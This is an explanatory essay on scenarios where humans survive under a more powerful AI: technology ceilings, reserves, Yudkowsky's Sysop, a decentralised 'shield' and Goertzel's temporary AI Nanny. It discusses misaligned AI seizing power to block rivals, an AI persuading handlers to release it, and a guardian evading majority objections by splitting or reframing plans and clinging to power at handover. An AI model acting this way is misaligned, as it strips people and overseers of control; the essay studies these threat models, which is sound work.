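# Technology ceilings, guardian AIs and human reserves: how people might live under a more powerful AI

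## Why would surviving humans be kept below a certain level of technology?

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have described outcomes between human extinction and human control of the world. In these futures, people survive and run their own local affairs, but something more powerful limits what they may invent or build. Depending on the writer, this is a human authority, a benevolent AI, or an AI with aims nobody intended.

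A *technology ceiling* is an enforced limit on what a population may invent, build or own. A *guardian AI* is an AI powerful enough to protect and restrain humanity as a whole. A *reserve* is a territory, a habitat or a share of computing power that an AI leaves to humans while it controls the rest.

All of this assumes superintelligence, which *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) describes as general intelligence far beyond human level. Such an AI is *misaligned* if its aims differ from those its makers intended. A mistake in how people specified or trained the system can cause this without any malice. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) sets out the common argument that giving an AI reliably desirable goals requires solving open technical problems.

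This worry is older than most of the terms now used to discuss it. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a magazine article about an early robot, Darrach (1970) reported a conversation with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Discussing computers that ran a country's economy or its nuclear defences, Minsky said that once computers had control, people might never get it back: "We would survive at their sufferance." With luck, he said, the machines might keep people as pets. He also expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, which was badly wrong. His remark about pets doesn't explain why the machines would hold people back, but later writers gave a reason.

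### Losing the future without losing lives

People in a reserve might be healthy, rich and safe, yet live in a world where humanity can no longer decide its own future. This loss is usually called *disempowerment*, whether or not people survive. Bales separates three things that the word can cover. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to make good day-to-day lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. These can occur separately. A generous reserve would spare its inhabitants incapacitation but disenfranchise them almost completely.

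*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could also lose power slowly, without a coup. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human labour and human taxpayers. As AI takes over the work, that dependence disappears, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. In the milder version, people stay prosperous but lose their influence over an economy that increasingly serves the needs of AI systems. Their situation would be much like living in a comfortable reserve, although nobody would have planned it.

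Philosophers who study the worst risks to humanity count a permanent loss of this kind among them, even if nobody dies. The term *existential risk* goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His definition, reproduced in LessWrong's *Existential risk*, covers the annihilation of intelligent life from Earth and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If either happens, it is an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The essay *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that this potential includes that of humanity's descendants, whether or not they are still *Homo sapiens*.

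Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone is too narrow. A nuclear war might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning, or an oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Humanity would survive in both cases, but it would lose the difference between the future it gets and the one it would otherwise have had, and most of that loss would fall long after the event. Greaves therefore considers a broader definition, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

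This definition could apply even to a benevolent technology ceiling. Suppose that without a ban on spaceflight, humans would have lived on a thousand worlds, including Earth, all equally populous and equally happy. With the ban, they live only on Earth for the same length of time. If the value of a future is the sum of the wellbeing in it, the ban eliminates 99.9% of that value, even if nobody on Earth is worse off than people are today.

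Many people will reject that calculation. Greaves notes that the badness of extinction is controversial, and that much depends on whether total wellbeing is the right thing to count. "Person-affecting" views hold, roughly, that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and it is hard to say whom the 999 empty worlds harm. What the AI does with those worlds might matter too. Greaves allows that a takeover need not be an existential catastrophe if whatever takes over creates large numbers of flourishing lives. A takeover by an AI that kept humans on one planet and filled the others with happy minds would be hard to classify.

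Timing is also a problem, because someone who lived through a takeover could not know whether it would last. If the definition depends on what actually happens, a ceiling that ends after a century may turn out never to have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves also considers definitions based on *expected* value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability, mainly to avoid a different problem. If only results count, helping somebody across the road would be an existential catastrophe if it unforeseeably led to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Using expected value also eases the problem of timing, because people could estimate soon after a takeover how much it had worsened humanity's prospects.

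Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, use a more forgiving standard. They rank outcomes by how well humans fare:

1. At least one person survives, perhaps in a "zoo" or as an upload (a human mind copied into and run on a computer).
2. A group survives and may rebuild to some extent, for example because the AI halts or leaves Earth.
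3. There is no AI catastrophe because there is no advanced AI, whether through a comprehensive ban or because the technology never gets that far.
4. Civilisation continues in much its present form with the benefits of AI added, probably under some kind of "AI Nanny", their term for a guardian system that controls the world without improving itself.
5. A superintelligence maximises human values.

Turchin and colleagues call levels 3 to 5 acceptable and the two below them unacceptable. A permanent, comprehensive ban on AI therefore passes their test. It might well fail Bostrom's test if it also kept humanity from achieving most of its potential.

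### The problem of a second superintelligence

People who have built one superintelligence can probably build another. A *rival AI* is a second superintelligence, built by humans, that could challenge the one in charge.

Bales gives two reasons why an AI might want power over people. It could use their labour, and it could stop them from threatening it. People who act freely might try to switch the AI off, or they might build a competing system. Switching the AI off seems less likely to work as it grows stronger, but a competing system could grow stronger too.

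Bales suggests that an AI might only need to restrict access to a small number of dangerous technologies to remove humanity as a threat, much as governments already do with individuals. The basic logic of a technology ceiling is that the AI doesn't need to run anyone's life as long as nobody can make these technologies. Writers disagree about whether a misaligned AI would do even this much when killing everyone might take less effort.

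How strict the limits were would depend on the AI's goals. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system whose goal is to give advice on a single trade within the next minute with one whose goal is to make money, where more is always better and nothing constrains when or how. The adviser has almost nothing to protect from human interference. The money-maker, if it pursued its goal as hard as possible, might treat even slight interference as a threat and repress people to prevent it. So a ceiling under a misaligned AI could range from a ban on certain computers to a general suppression of human initiative.

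Bales doubts that the motive would last. The case for control depends on the AI being strong enough to control humans but still weak enough to need or fear them. A far more capable AI would gain little from human labour and have little reason to fear human anger, so it might leave people alone. Bales also guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

The possibility of a rival AI partly answers this doubt, because the danger would come from what people build rather than from the people themselves. But this answer works only if a new AI could catch up. An AI that already held most of the world's energy and computers could presumably design its own successors faster than humans could design a competitor, so a rival built by humans would stay weak. A head start would offer less protection if a discovery that took few resources could produce a sudden leap in ability. Nobody knows which is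 closer to the truth. An AI that was unsure might still prefer a ban if it had to give up little to enforce one.

Powers that wish people well face the same problem. Turchin and colleagues distinguish "local" solutions to AI safety, which make one particular AI safe, from "global" ones, which deal with every AI that anyone might build. A method that aligned one system perfectly would not stop a careless laboratory in another country from building a dangerous one. Their global solutions fall into four groups: prevent advanced AI altogether, let the first superintelligence prevent all others, have many AIs police one another, or make humans part of the AI. A government that feared superintelligence would have a reason to adopt the first. A benevolent AI would have a reason to carry out the second, to protect people from a later, badly made system. A misaligned AI would do the same to protect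 itself, and an engineer whose project was shut down might find it hard to tell which kind of AI had done it.

### Ceilings, supervisors and reserves

A power that lets people live can respond in three ways to the risk that they will build a rival AI. It can remove their ability to build one, watch for attempts, or accept the risk.

An authority could prevent people from building AI by imposing a technology ceiling. Turchin and colleagues list scarce inputs that it might restrict, including supercomputers, chip factories, knowledge of how to build AI, and electricity. Another option is to have a supervisor, either a guardian AI or a human surveillance state, watch for attempts to build AI. The authority could also accept the risk and rely on a head start or a balance among several AIs.

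A reserve makes both removal and monitoring easier. Its inhabitants have limited land, energy and computing power, so anything they build starts small, and the supervisor has a smaller area to monitor. A reserve also leaves everything outside its border to the AI, which a misaligned AI might want for reasons unrelated to rivals.

Most arrangements would combine these instruments, and how strict each one has to be depends on the others. Without monitoring, a ceiling has to be well below the dangerous technology, because no one would notice a group working its way up from just underneath. A supervisor that could see everything might permit nearly everything and step in only at the last moment. People inside a reserve with a well-guarded border might safely have more technology than a government could allow across a whole planet.

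Because the same instruments turn up in very different worlds, it helps to ask four questions of any proposal:

- What does it forbid? The answer could be one act, such as building a superintelligence, or most of modern technology.
- Who enforces it?
- Who can change the rules? It could be the people who live under them, the enforcer, or nobody.
- When does it end? There might be a fixed date, a condition to meet, or no end at all.

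Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) has a set of twelve scenarios on which to try these questions out. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI. Six of them involve a ceiling, a supervisor or a reserve:

- Benevolent dictator: an AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people think this a good thing.
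- Gatekeeper: a superintelligence interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence.
- Protector god: a nearly all-powerful AI promotes human happiness while hiding so well that many people doubt it exists.
- Zookeeper: an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.
- 1984: a human surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and permanently halts progress toward superintelligence.
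- Reversion: humanity returns to a pre-technological way of life in the style of the Amish.

Another of the twelve, the libertarian utopia, shows what accepting the risk might look like. Humans and superintelligences live together peacefully because of property rights.

The six scenarios differ in how much they forbid, from the gatekeeper's single prohibition to reversion's rejection of nearly everything modern. Even a narrow prohibition can have wide effects, since in Conn's summary the gatekeeper leaves technological progress "forever stymied". An AI enforces the limits in four of the scenarios, and a human state does so in 1984. Conn names no enforcer for reversion, although a society of farmers would need some way to stop a later generation from developing technology again. The limit on progress is explicitly permanent in two of the six, gatekeeper and 1984.

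Conn does not say who could change the rules in any of the six scenarios. In the 1984 scenario, presumably whoever ran the state could. Under the four AIs, perhaps only the AI could, and people would then keep even wide freedoms only at what Minsky called its "sufferance".

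## How would a Sysop, an AI that acts as the world's operating system, work?

The Sysop is an older proposal than Tegmark's gatekeeper, which forbids only one thing but still halts technological progress. The Sysop would instead let people use almost any technology, even to make themselves superintelligent, and would block only certain acts, chiefly those that harm other people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed it in 2001 in a book-length document on designing a "Friendly" AI, roughly one that helps people and respects their wishes. "Sysop" is an old word for the system operator who runs a computer network.

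A Sysop is a superintelligent AI that serves as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and later for all of human space. Yudkowsky described it as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". On an ordinary computer, a program can't write to the disk directly. It sends a request to the operating system, which carries it out or returns an error. Under a Sysop, people would deal with physical matter in much the same way. The Sysop would refuse to kill someone, to give anyone more than their share of resources, or to upload a person against their will, but it would do nearly anything else that people asked.

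### From the first Friendly AI to the Sysop

Yudkowsky expected programmers to build a *seed AI*, a program that can understand and improve its own code, rather than build a Sysop directly. If the seed AI grew well beyond human intelligence and stayed Friendly, it would become what he called a *Transition Guide*, which would guide humanity through to whatever came next.

The Transition Guide would first have to decide whether to acquire great power at all. Yudkowsky thought it should. He argued that humans abuse power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and an AI has no such ancestors. He therefore saw no good reason for it not to pursue superintelligence and the greatest material power it could get "at maximum speed", though he added that this depends strictly on power corrupting only humans. But an AI could seek power without a human appetite for it, because power is useful for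 almost any large goal, including Bales's example of making money. So Yudkowsky's argument is reassuring only about an AI whose goals are already good.

If the AI did take power, Yudkowsky presumed that events would go like this:

1. It develops nanotechnology, the ability to build things with molecular precision, by the quickest physical route.
2. It builds a Sysop or turns itself into one.
3. The Sysop sweeps Earth with microscopic machines, or with whatever smaller ones physics allows.
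4. It offers everyone a choice. They can become uploads and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System, or they can stay on "Old Earth", perhaps only while they think about it.

Yudkowsky thought the first step might be very quick. An AI that had solved protein folding could order custom DNA from one laboratory and have another turn it into proteins, and he expected nanotechnology to follow in the time the laboratories took to fill the orders. AI systems have since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, and nothing like this has followed, although he was imagining a far more capable AI.

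The share in the fourth step is a six-billionth because the world had about six billion people in 2001. Nobody would have to buy it, because an AI with nanotechnology would have no use for money. A six-billionth of the Solar System, excluding the Sun, is about 440 trillion tonnes, roughly the mass of a rocky asteroid 70 kilometres across.

Such a fortune could still vanish quickly, because uploads can copy themselves. If the Sysop divided the Solar System again each time a new person appeared, humanity might clone itself into poverty within seconds. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the mass only once, among the people alive at the time, and keeping track of property after that. Anyone who wanted to create a new citizen would have to give that citizen at least a *minimum living space*. This might be enough computing power for the newcomer to run at full speed and keep forming memories until the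 universe ended, or at least until mining probes came back from another star.

This rule caps the population without directly limiting family size. Suppose someone's share is worth 1,000 minimum living spaces. They could create up to 999 new citizens and keep one space for themselves. If they created fewer and gave each a larger share, those children could have children of their own, but the original owner and all their descendants could never number more than 1,000 on that share. Everyone else's property would be unaffected. Yudkowsky offered this only to show that the problem has a solution, and he acknowledged that computing power might be plentiful enough to make the rule unnecessary.

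### Why not let every community run its own AI?

Yudkowsky compared the Sysop with the world of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998), in which most people are uploads living in *polises*. A polis is a self-governing community that runs on a computer perhaps a few metres across and may hold trillions of minds. The polises are at peace, and Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why freedom, immortality and wealth would have made everyone peaceful.

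Yudkowsky then imagined how such a world might come about. Each new superintelligent AI founds a polis with its own definition of Friendliness, and people choose where to live. Most of the AIs are good, and the few bad ones keep to themselves. Eventually somebody builds an aggressor, which consumes everyone in the Solar System who isn't already protected by an existing superintelligence. He compared this to flipping through a deck of cards, where the ace of spades turns up sooner or later.

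Yudkowsky put no number on the danger. If each new AI independently has a chance *p* of being an aggressor, the chance of no aggressor among *n* AIs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, for example, this chance is about 37% after 100 AIs and under 1% after 500.

| Chance that each AI is an aggressor | No aggressor in 10 AIs | In 100 | In 500 | In 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | almost nil |
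| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Making each AI ten times safer lets people build about ten times as many for the same overall risk, but some risk remains as long as they keep building.

The calculation depends heavily on the AIs being independent of each other. AIs that share a design would tend to be good or bad together. If they were all alike, the chance of no aggressor would stay at 99% however many there were. The calculation also assumes that builders never learn to make safer AIs. If the risk began at 1% and halved with each new AI, the total risk over an endless series would be no more than 2%.

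The assumption that one aggressor is enough is more doubtful. The hundredth AI would arrive in a Solar System where ninety-nine others already held most of the matter and energy. In Yudkowsky's story, the older AIs defend their own inhabitants and let the aggressor take everyone else. If they also agreed to protect outsiders, a newcomer would have to defeat all of them together. Its chances would depend on whether attack beats defence at the limits of technology, and Yudkowsky said that this could go either way.

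His second argument applies if defence is stronger than attack. The rulers of a polis with unbreakable defences could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and no one outside could stop it. Yudkowsky thought this "hell polis" an even worse moral problem than war. This argument is also harder to answer than the deck argument, because an alliance of good polises could hold off an aggressor but couldn't rescue anyone from behind unbreakable defences. An authority could prevent a hell polis only if it was already there before the defences went up, as the Sysop would be, because everything in the Solar System would run on it.

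However, building a Sysop also means drawing a card from the deck. If the first AI also has a 1% chance of being bad, one draw looks much better than a hundred, but a bad Sysop would leave people no other polis to flee to. If the chance of failure is high, neither plan is any good, because the first draw would probably end in disaster. The deck argument favours a Sysop only if people can build one very reliably.

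### Living on top of the system

Communities under a Sysop might live in different ways by running their own virtual operating systems on top of it, which Yudkowsky called "Sysop skins". A skin could have its own laws, customs and perhaps its own apparent physics. The Sysop would intervene if people tried to write a skin that let them create and abuse a conscious being. Yudkowsky doubted that the future would look like this, because it didn't seem strange enough to him.

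People who disliked interference might never notice any. In Yudkowsky's example, they could do what they liked with any matter they controlled until they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house. The interface would then report an "illegal operation". He admitted that this picture was childishly human, but he meant it to show that an all-powerful AI needn't be meddlesome.

A Sysop might rarely interfere, but it would have to watch everything. To block the laser and nothing else, it must see what everybody is building and work out what each thing is for. To prevent cruelty, it must also decide which computer programs can suffer. Whether people would be free under such a ruler is a further question.

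Old Earth might become a refuge for *pedestrians*, people who choose to remain human and keep twentieth-century technology. Yudkowsky liked the word because pedestrians are slow and get rained on, but they still have rights and nobody may run them over. Their technology ceiling would be voluntary, unlike most of those in this literature.

He suggested that it would be fair to leave Earth to the people who stayed if they made up at least as large a fraction of humanity as Earth does of the Solar System's mass. Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of the planets, so only about 13 million people out of six billion would need to stay. If the Sun's mass is included, the number drops to about 18,000.

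The Sysop would stay on Earth too, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes". It would stop anyone from launching a hell polis, absorbing the other refugees or creating an AI on a home computer to torment it. People who had turned down everything the new world offered would still live under its basic rules, because a single pedestrian with a computer could otherwise bring back the problem the Sysop exists to solve.

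### Who decides whether there should be a Sysop?

Yudkowsky himself listed several objections to a Sysop: no single entity can be trusted with power, it is unsafe to make all of humanity depend on one system, and it is morally wrong to impose any one underlying rule, including the Sysop's. He also raised the objection that people who simply hate Sysops would perhaps suffer more frustration in total than the inmates of hell polises.

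He answered that these are all factual claims, and that if one of them is true, a Friendly AI will discover this and set up many independent civilisations instead. He thought the programmers should build an AI that cares about the right things rather than decide the matter themselves. The choice between a Sysop and a collection of polises would then follow from the AI's values and from facts that nobody knows yet. He would have given up the Sysop himself if someone had shown that the two problems didn't exist or that a Sysop wouldn't help.

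This answer works fairly well for the basket objection, which is at least partly about probabilities, but badly for the claim that imposing a single rule is wrong. Someone who believes that no one may rule others without their consent would object even if the results were good. The answer also makes the AI the judge of its own trustworthiness. If its values were wrong from the start, or drifted later, its judgment about whether it should rule would probably be wrong too.

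### Checks and balances instead of a ruler

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann reject the idea of a single AI in charge. All three wrote for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with nanotechnology and other powerful technologies. They think a takeover by one AI could at best bring a "Benevolent Dictator". They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and started asking whether there had to be a single ruler.

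Their alternative starts from the claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence. A person in a box who is passed problems through a window will solve many that a tank of algae and fish can't, and an industrial civilisation in the box will solve vastly more. Civilisation has no overall goal, but much of it consists of voluntary dealings that people expect to gain from, so it tends, imperfectly, to move in ways that benefit some people and harm nobody. Peterson and colleagues would strengthen this process and have many AIs join it, each serving different people and none able to dominate.

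They take the United States Constitution as a model. Its framers, they say, wanted to avoid tyranny more than to design the best possible government, so they set the parts of the state against one another, even though this made government somewhat slower and less efficient. With such a design, AI builders also wouldn't have to settle what humanity really wants, which philosophers have disagreed about for thousands of years.

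Peterson and colleagues agree that one AI might pull ahead of all others very suddenly, and that this is more likely and more dangerous than a gradual rise. They reply that anybody who could give such an AI the right goals could also stop it from taking over, and could spread the breakthrough among many parties instead. That doesn't quite follow, because a team might know how to make its own AI well-behaved but have no means of restraining the AIs that others build with the same knowledge. Spreading the breakthrough widely would also lead to more powerful AIs being built, which raises the chance that at least one is dangerous.

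They propose a "shield" against aggressors, an idea from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. The shield would be a network of automatic watchers that monitor the world and one another, respond to attacks and act at once against any watcher that malfunctions. The watchers would show private information to humans only when something met a criterion that everyone had agreed on in advance. The design would be open to inspection, and all parties would switch the shield on together, so that nobody had to trust a single institution.

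Once running, such a shield would hold what Peterson and colleagues call "an effective monopoly of force" and do much of a Sysop's job. It would differ mainly in who controls it, since faulty watchers would face other watchers who could stop them, while a faulty Sysop would have nothing above or beside it. The weak point is setting it up, because whoever finished a working design first would be tempted to strike before the rest were ready, and even peaceful parties might strike for fear that someone else would. Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer" to this. A shield could also stop a hell polis only if its watchers could see inside it.

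They also worry about how people would live once machines did all work better than humans. People would earn little or nothing from their skills, but in an economy growing extraordinarily fast, even a small amount of capital would bring large returns. So they revive another of Drexler's proposals, "Inheritance Day", when everyone alive would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space. Most of each share would start in trust and pass to its owner gradually, because few people have managed such wealth. They admit that nobody has worked out how to define an equal share of space when people value its parts differently.

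This is close to Yudkowsky's six-billionth share. Both plans divide space only once, so that families gain no extra space by having more children. They differ in who guarantees the property. A Sysop would block theft, as an operating system blocks an illegal operation. In the decentralised world, a person's title to an asteroid is worth something only as long as AIs far stronger than that person respect it.

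Peterson and colleagues rely on computer security for much of that protection. They point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which its makers have mathematically proved secure. A sound proof holds however clever the attacker is, so in principle people could build systems today that a superintelligence couldn't break into. But the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as described, and a manufacturer might have hidden a back door in the chip. An AI might also talk its handlers into letting it out, though Peterson and colleagues think the handlers would have to be implausibly gullible.

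Yudkowsky and Miller continue the argument for four hours in Foresight Institute Radio's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*. Their subjects include seL4 and Rowhammer, an attack that exploits the physical behaviour of memory chips.

### How Yudkowsky's view changed

Yudkowsky soon disowned his 2001 writing, and his homepage later advised readers to treat anything he wrote in or before that year as the work of a different person with the same name. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a forum discussion of the document, one participant agrees that it is obsolete but says some people at the Singularity Institute still found important points in it that appear nowhere else.

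The first big change came in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed that the AI begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to "the people we wished we were". Where these wishes agreed strongly enough, the AI would act on them, and its first act might be to replace itself. Programmers would write no rights into this AI, whereas the Sysop had its basic rules from the start. Yudkowsky said that if he tried to write down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

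So humanity might choose to allow the hell polis after all. Suppose only a fifth of people care about fairness. The rest might vote for a rule that lets anyone do anything with their own computing power, including creating innocent beings and torturing them, since they would lose nothing by it. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" and declined to rule it out in advance, because he thought dictating the result would amount to taking over the world. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off but couldn't steer it.

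He had also become less of a libertarian. He used to want a world where no one was touched, even slightly, without agreeing to it, but by 2004 he was no longer sure. One of his examples was that an AI that followed only a baby's wishes might never let it grow into an ordinary human, because a baby has no wish to become one. He also reasoned that a system based on humanity's joint wishes could later turn itself into one based on individual rights, but not the reverse, so starting with the joint system kept more options open.

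In the same essay he described a world that he would like to live in, but insisted that programmers shouldn't build it into the AI. It would have a few background rules that work like laws of nature, simple enough for anyone to learn. Humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god". The arrangement would give people "a breathing space to grow up", and their direct votes would count for more as they grew wiser. The Sysop of 2001 had seemed much more permanent. But Yudkowsky guessed that humanity might still adopt a permanent bill of rights that bound every later system.

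Critics thought Yudkowsky had neglected the problem of who would build such an AI. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that the proposal discounted the politics of the period before the AI exists. The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection in 2008, during a long debate with Yudkowsky over how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. Yudkowsky had written in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that he pictured a good superintelligence setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background and finally vanishing when people no longer needed it. Hanson replied in the comments that an AI built to serve everybody's wishes would still be carrying out its makers' idea of what is good, and that many people would see the attempt to put it in charge as "an act of war against them".

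Yudkowsky answered that a person who divides a pie fairly is not the same as one who grabs all of it. This answers the charge of selfishness well, but Hanson's point was also about how other people would react. A government that learned of the project might act against it before knowing how fair the division would be.

A month later, *Free to Optimize* (2009) explained why Yudkowsky wanted a ruler who fades away. Suppose that an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250. Although you earned nearly all of the money, your work made no difference to the total, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing. Suppose instead that an AI gives you $1,000,000 and leaves you alone, and you earn another $999,750. This second AI has helped you far more and controlled your life less, because every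 dollar you earned added to your total.

By this test, a guardian should avoid guaranteeing how people's lives turn out. Yudkowsky suggested a world with improved rules, stable enough for people to plan around and free of "meddling gods". He noted that nobody prays to gravity for exceptions, as people do to gods. An interface that refuses the same few acts for everyone comes close to what he suggested. A Sysop that granted every request might not, because people could come to rely on it for everything and stop using their own strength.

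By 2025 Yudkowsky no longer wanted anyone to build such an AI soon. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligence built on the current course would very probably kill everyone. They still think humanity should create one someday, after it understands the problem far better.

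Yudkowsky and Soares also reject a "top-down, harshly limited, tightly controlled future", and say that locking civilisation into twenty-first-century values for ever would be dystopian. The future they hope for would contain many strange kinds of mind, perhaps including some that care nothing for variety or conscious life. But they would create such minds only with "appropriate guardrails in place", and would never leave them free to kill their neighbours or prevent neighbours from coming into existence. The Sysop was meant to provide similar protection. Yudkowsky and Soares don't name a Sysop or anything else to enforce these guardrails, although something would have to be strong enough to hold a superintelligence to them.

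## How would a temporary guardian work, and would it give up power?

A Sysop would stay for as long as it judged that people needed one. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel instead proposed a guardian that would have to leave by a fixed date. This mildly superhuman AI would protect people from themselves and their technology, "not forever, but just for a while". People would use that time to work out how to bring about a good *Singularity*, the upheaval he expected once machines became vastly more intelligent than people. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children as they grow up and then leaves.

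### Goertzel's design

The nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and in physical places, and it would control a huge number of robots. It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve its built-in goals. Goertzel sketched seven of these:

- Don't modify these goals.
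- Don't increase or otherwise change your own general intelligence rapidly.
- Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, housing and computers.
- Prevent the development of technologies that would threaten your ability to carry out your other goals.
- Don't do anything whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew about it in advance.
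- Stay open to suggestions from thoughtful humans that you may be misinterpreting your goals.

Installing a temporary guardian would take either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting without asking the others. Its builders might also add a secret override that made it obey only them. Goertzel answered that anyone who suspected an override would probably capture the builders and torture them for the password, and that this risk gave them a reason not to add one. That is a weak safeguard, because builders who added no override would face the same risk. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is more promising.

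He didn't much like his own idea. He described himself as a rebel who hates bosses, and compared the nanny to government, which he thought offensive but better than rule by armed gangs.

His case for building one rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
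3. Humans become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. A nanny is much easier to build than something that would very probably launch a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable.

Goertzel presented the first four as factual claims he thought likely, and the fifth as a value judgment. He used the factual claims against other people's plans. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had suggested giving up only selected dangerous technologies, but Goertzel doubted that anyone could enforce this without something like a nanny. Others wanted to give up far more, and Goertzel replied that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than an example to follow.

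The value judgment is the reason for the end date. Someone content to live under a nanny could accept the other four premises and build the same machine with no end date. Goertzel raised this possibility himself in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), which considers why humanity might never create a superintelligence. The paper suggests that people might build a nanny either to delay the Singularity until they understood it better or to forestall it "eternally". Whether the guardian is temporary therefore depends on one line in its list of goals, which its builders could leave out.

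### Where the goals conflict

The nanny must block technologies that threaten its work, but it must also hand the world to a more intelligent AI, and few things would threaten its work more. People would have to do research and build prototypes before that AI was ready. The commenter jimrandomh pointed this out on the forum LessWrong, under *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), a post about Goertzel's essay. Carl Shulman replied that the nanny would probably block only unauthorised or unsupervised work.

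This removes the contradiction, but the nanny would then decide which laboratories could work on its successor and how far their experiments could go. If it was slightly too cautious in each decision, there might be no successor ready after 200 years, even though it had never refused to hand over power.

Another conflict is between the nanny refusing to change its goals and admitting that it has misread them. It can do both if it acts like a court that may reinterpret a constitution but not amend it. Suppose it takes "disease" to include pregnancy. A sensible person could point out the mistake, and the nanny could correct its reading without changing the goal. But if the programmers wrote down the wrong goal, the nanny has read it correctly and is strongly inhibited from changing it. Goertzel answered only "Oops" when he imagined a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal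 flaw soon after the nanny was switched on, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

Openness to correction also gives people a way to attack the system. As jimrandomh noted, it is very hard to build an AI that accepts good corrections but can't be talked into bad ones. He suggested this might work if the nanny took corrections only from a small group of exceptionally good thinkers, provided they kept their sanity and values as they grew very old. Those few people would have enormous influence over the world.

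Even fixed goals can change in meaning as the world changes. For example, the nanny has to respect the wishes of a majority of humans, but if uploads can copy themselves, it has to decide whether a person with a million copies gets one vote or a million.

The rule about majorities also conflicts with the nanny's job of protecting people from dangers they can't see. Suppose it discovers that anyone could turn a popular new cancer treatment into a plague. Most people would object to a ban on the treatment if they didn't know the reason, but most might agree if they did. The nanny could hardly explain the reason publicly without telling terrorists how to make the plague. It would have to predict what people would say if they knew, and Goertzel's rule doesn't specify how much they should know. If the prediction assumes they know only about the ban, they could veto their own protection, but if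 it assumes they know everything the nanny knows, it describes the views of hypothetical people and nobody can check it.

A nanny could also avoid objections without breaking the rule. According to jimrandomh, whether people object depends more on how someone presents an action than on the action itself. The nanny could divide an objectionable plan into harmless-looking pieces, or do something too complicated for anyone to understand. People might also come to trust it so much that they never objected to anything.

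### Who judges the successor?

The handover goal requires the next AI to be more intelligent but doesn't require it to be good. If the nanny took this literally, it might have to give control of the world to a dangerous AI in year 200 because nothing better was available. If the goal also required the successor to be safe, somebody would have to decide whether it was.

The nanny would be poorly placed to do this, because its successor would be far more intelligent than it is. When people asked how the nanny would recognise a threatening new technology, Goertzel told them to imagine a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. At the handover, the nanny would be in the chimpanzees' position. Goertzel also argued that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involves "a huge, almost surely irreducible uncertainty", and this would apply to the nanny's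 successor.

People could vote instead, but they might vote to keep the nanny. By then they might have lived for two centuries without disease or poverty, and the alternative would be an AI that nobody fully understood. If a strong majority opposed the handover, the nanny would have one goal that required it to step down and another that required it to stay. On LessWrong, Richard Kennaway compared the plan to British income tax, which Parliament introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. The tax still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time.

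People might be more willing to give up the nanny AI if it had abolished involuntary death, because many of those who switched it on would still be alive to remember life without it.

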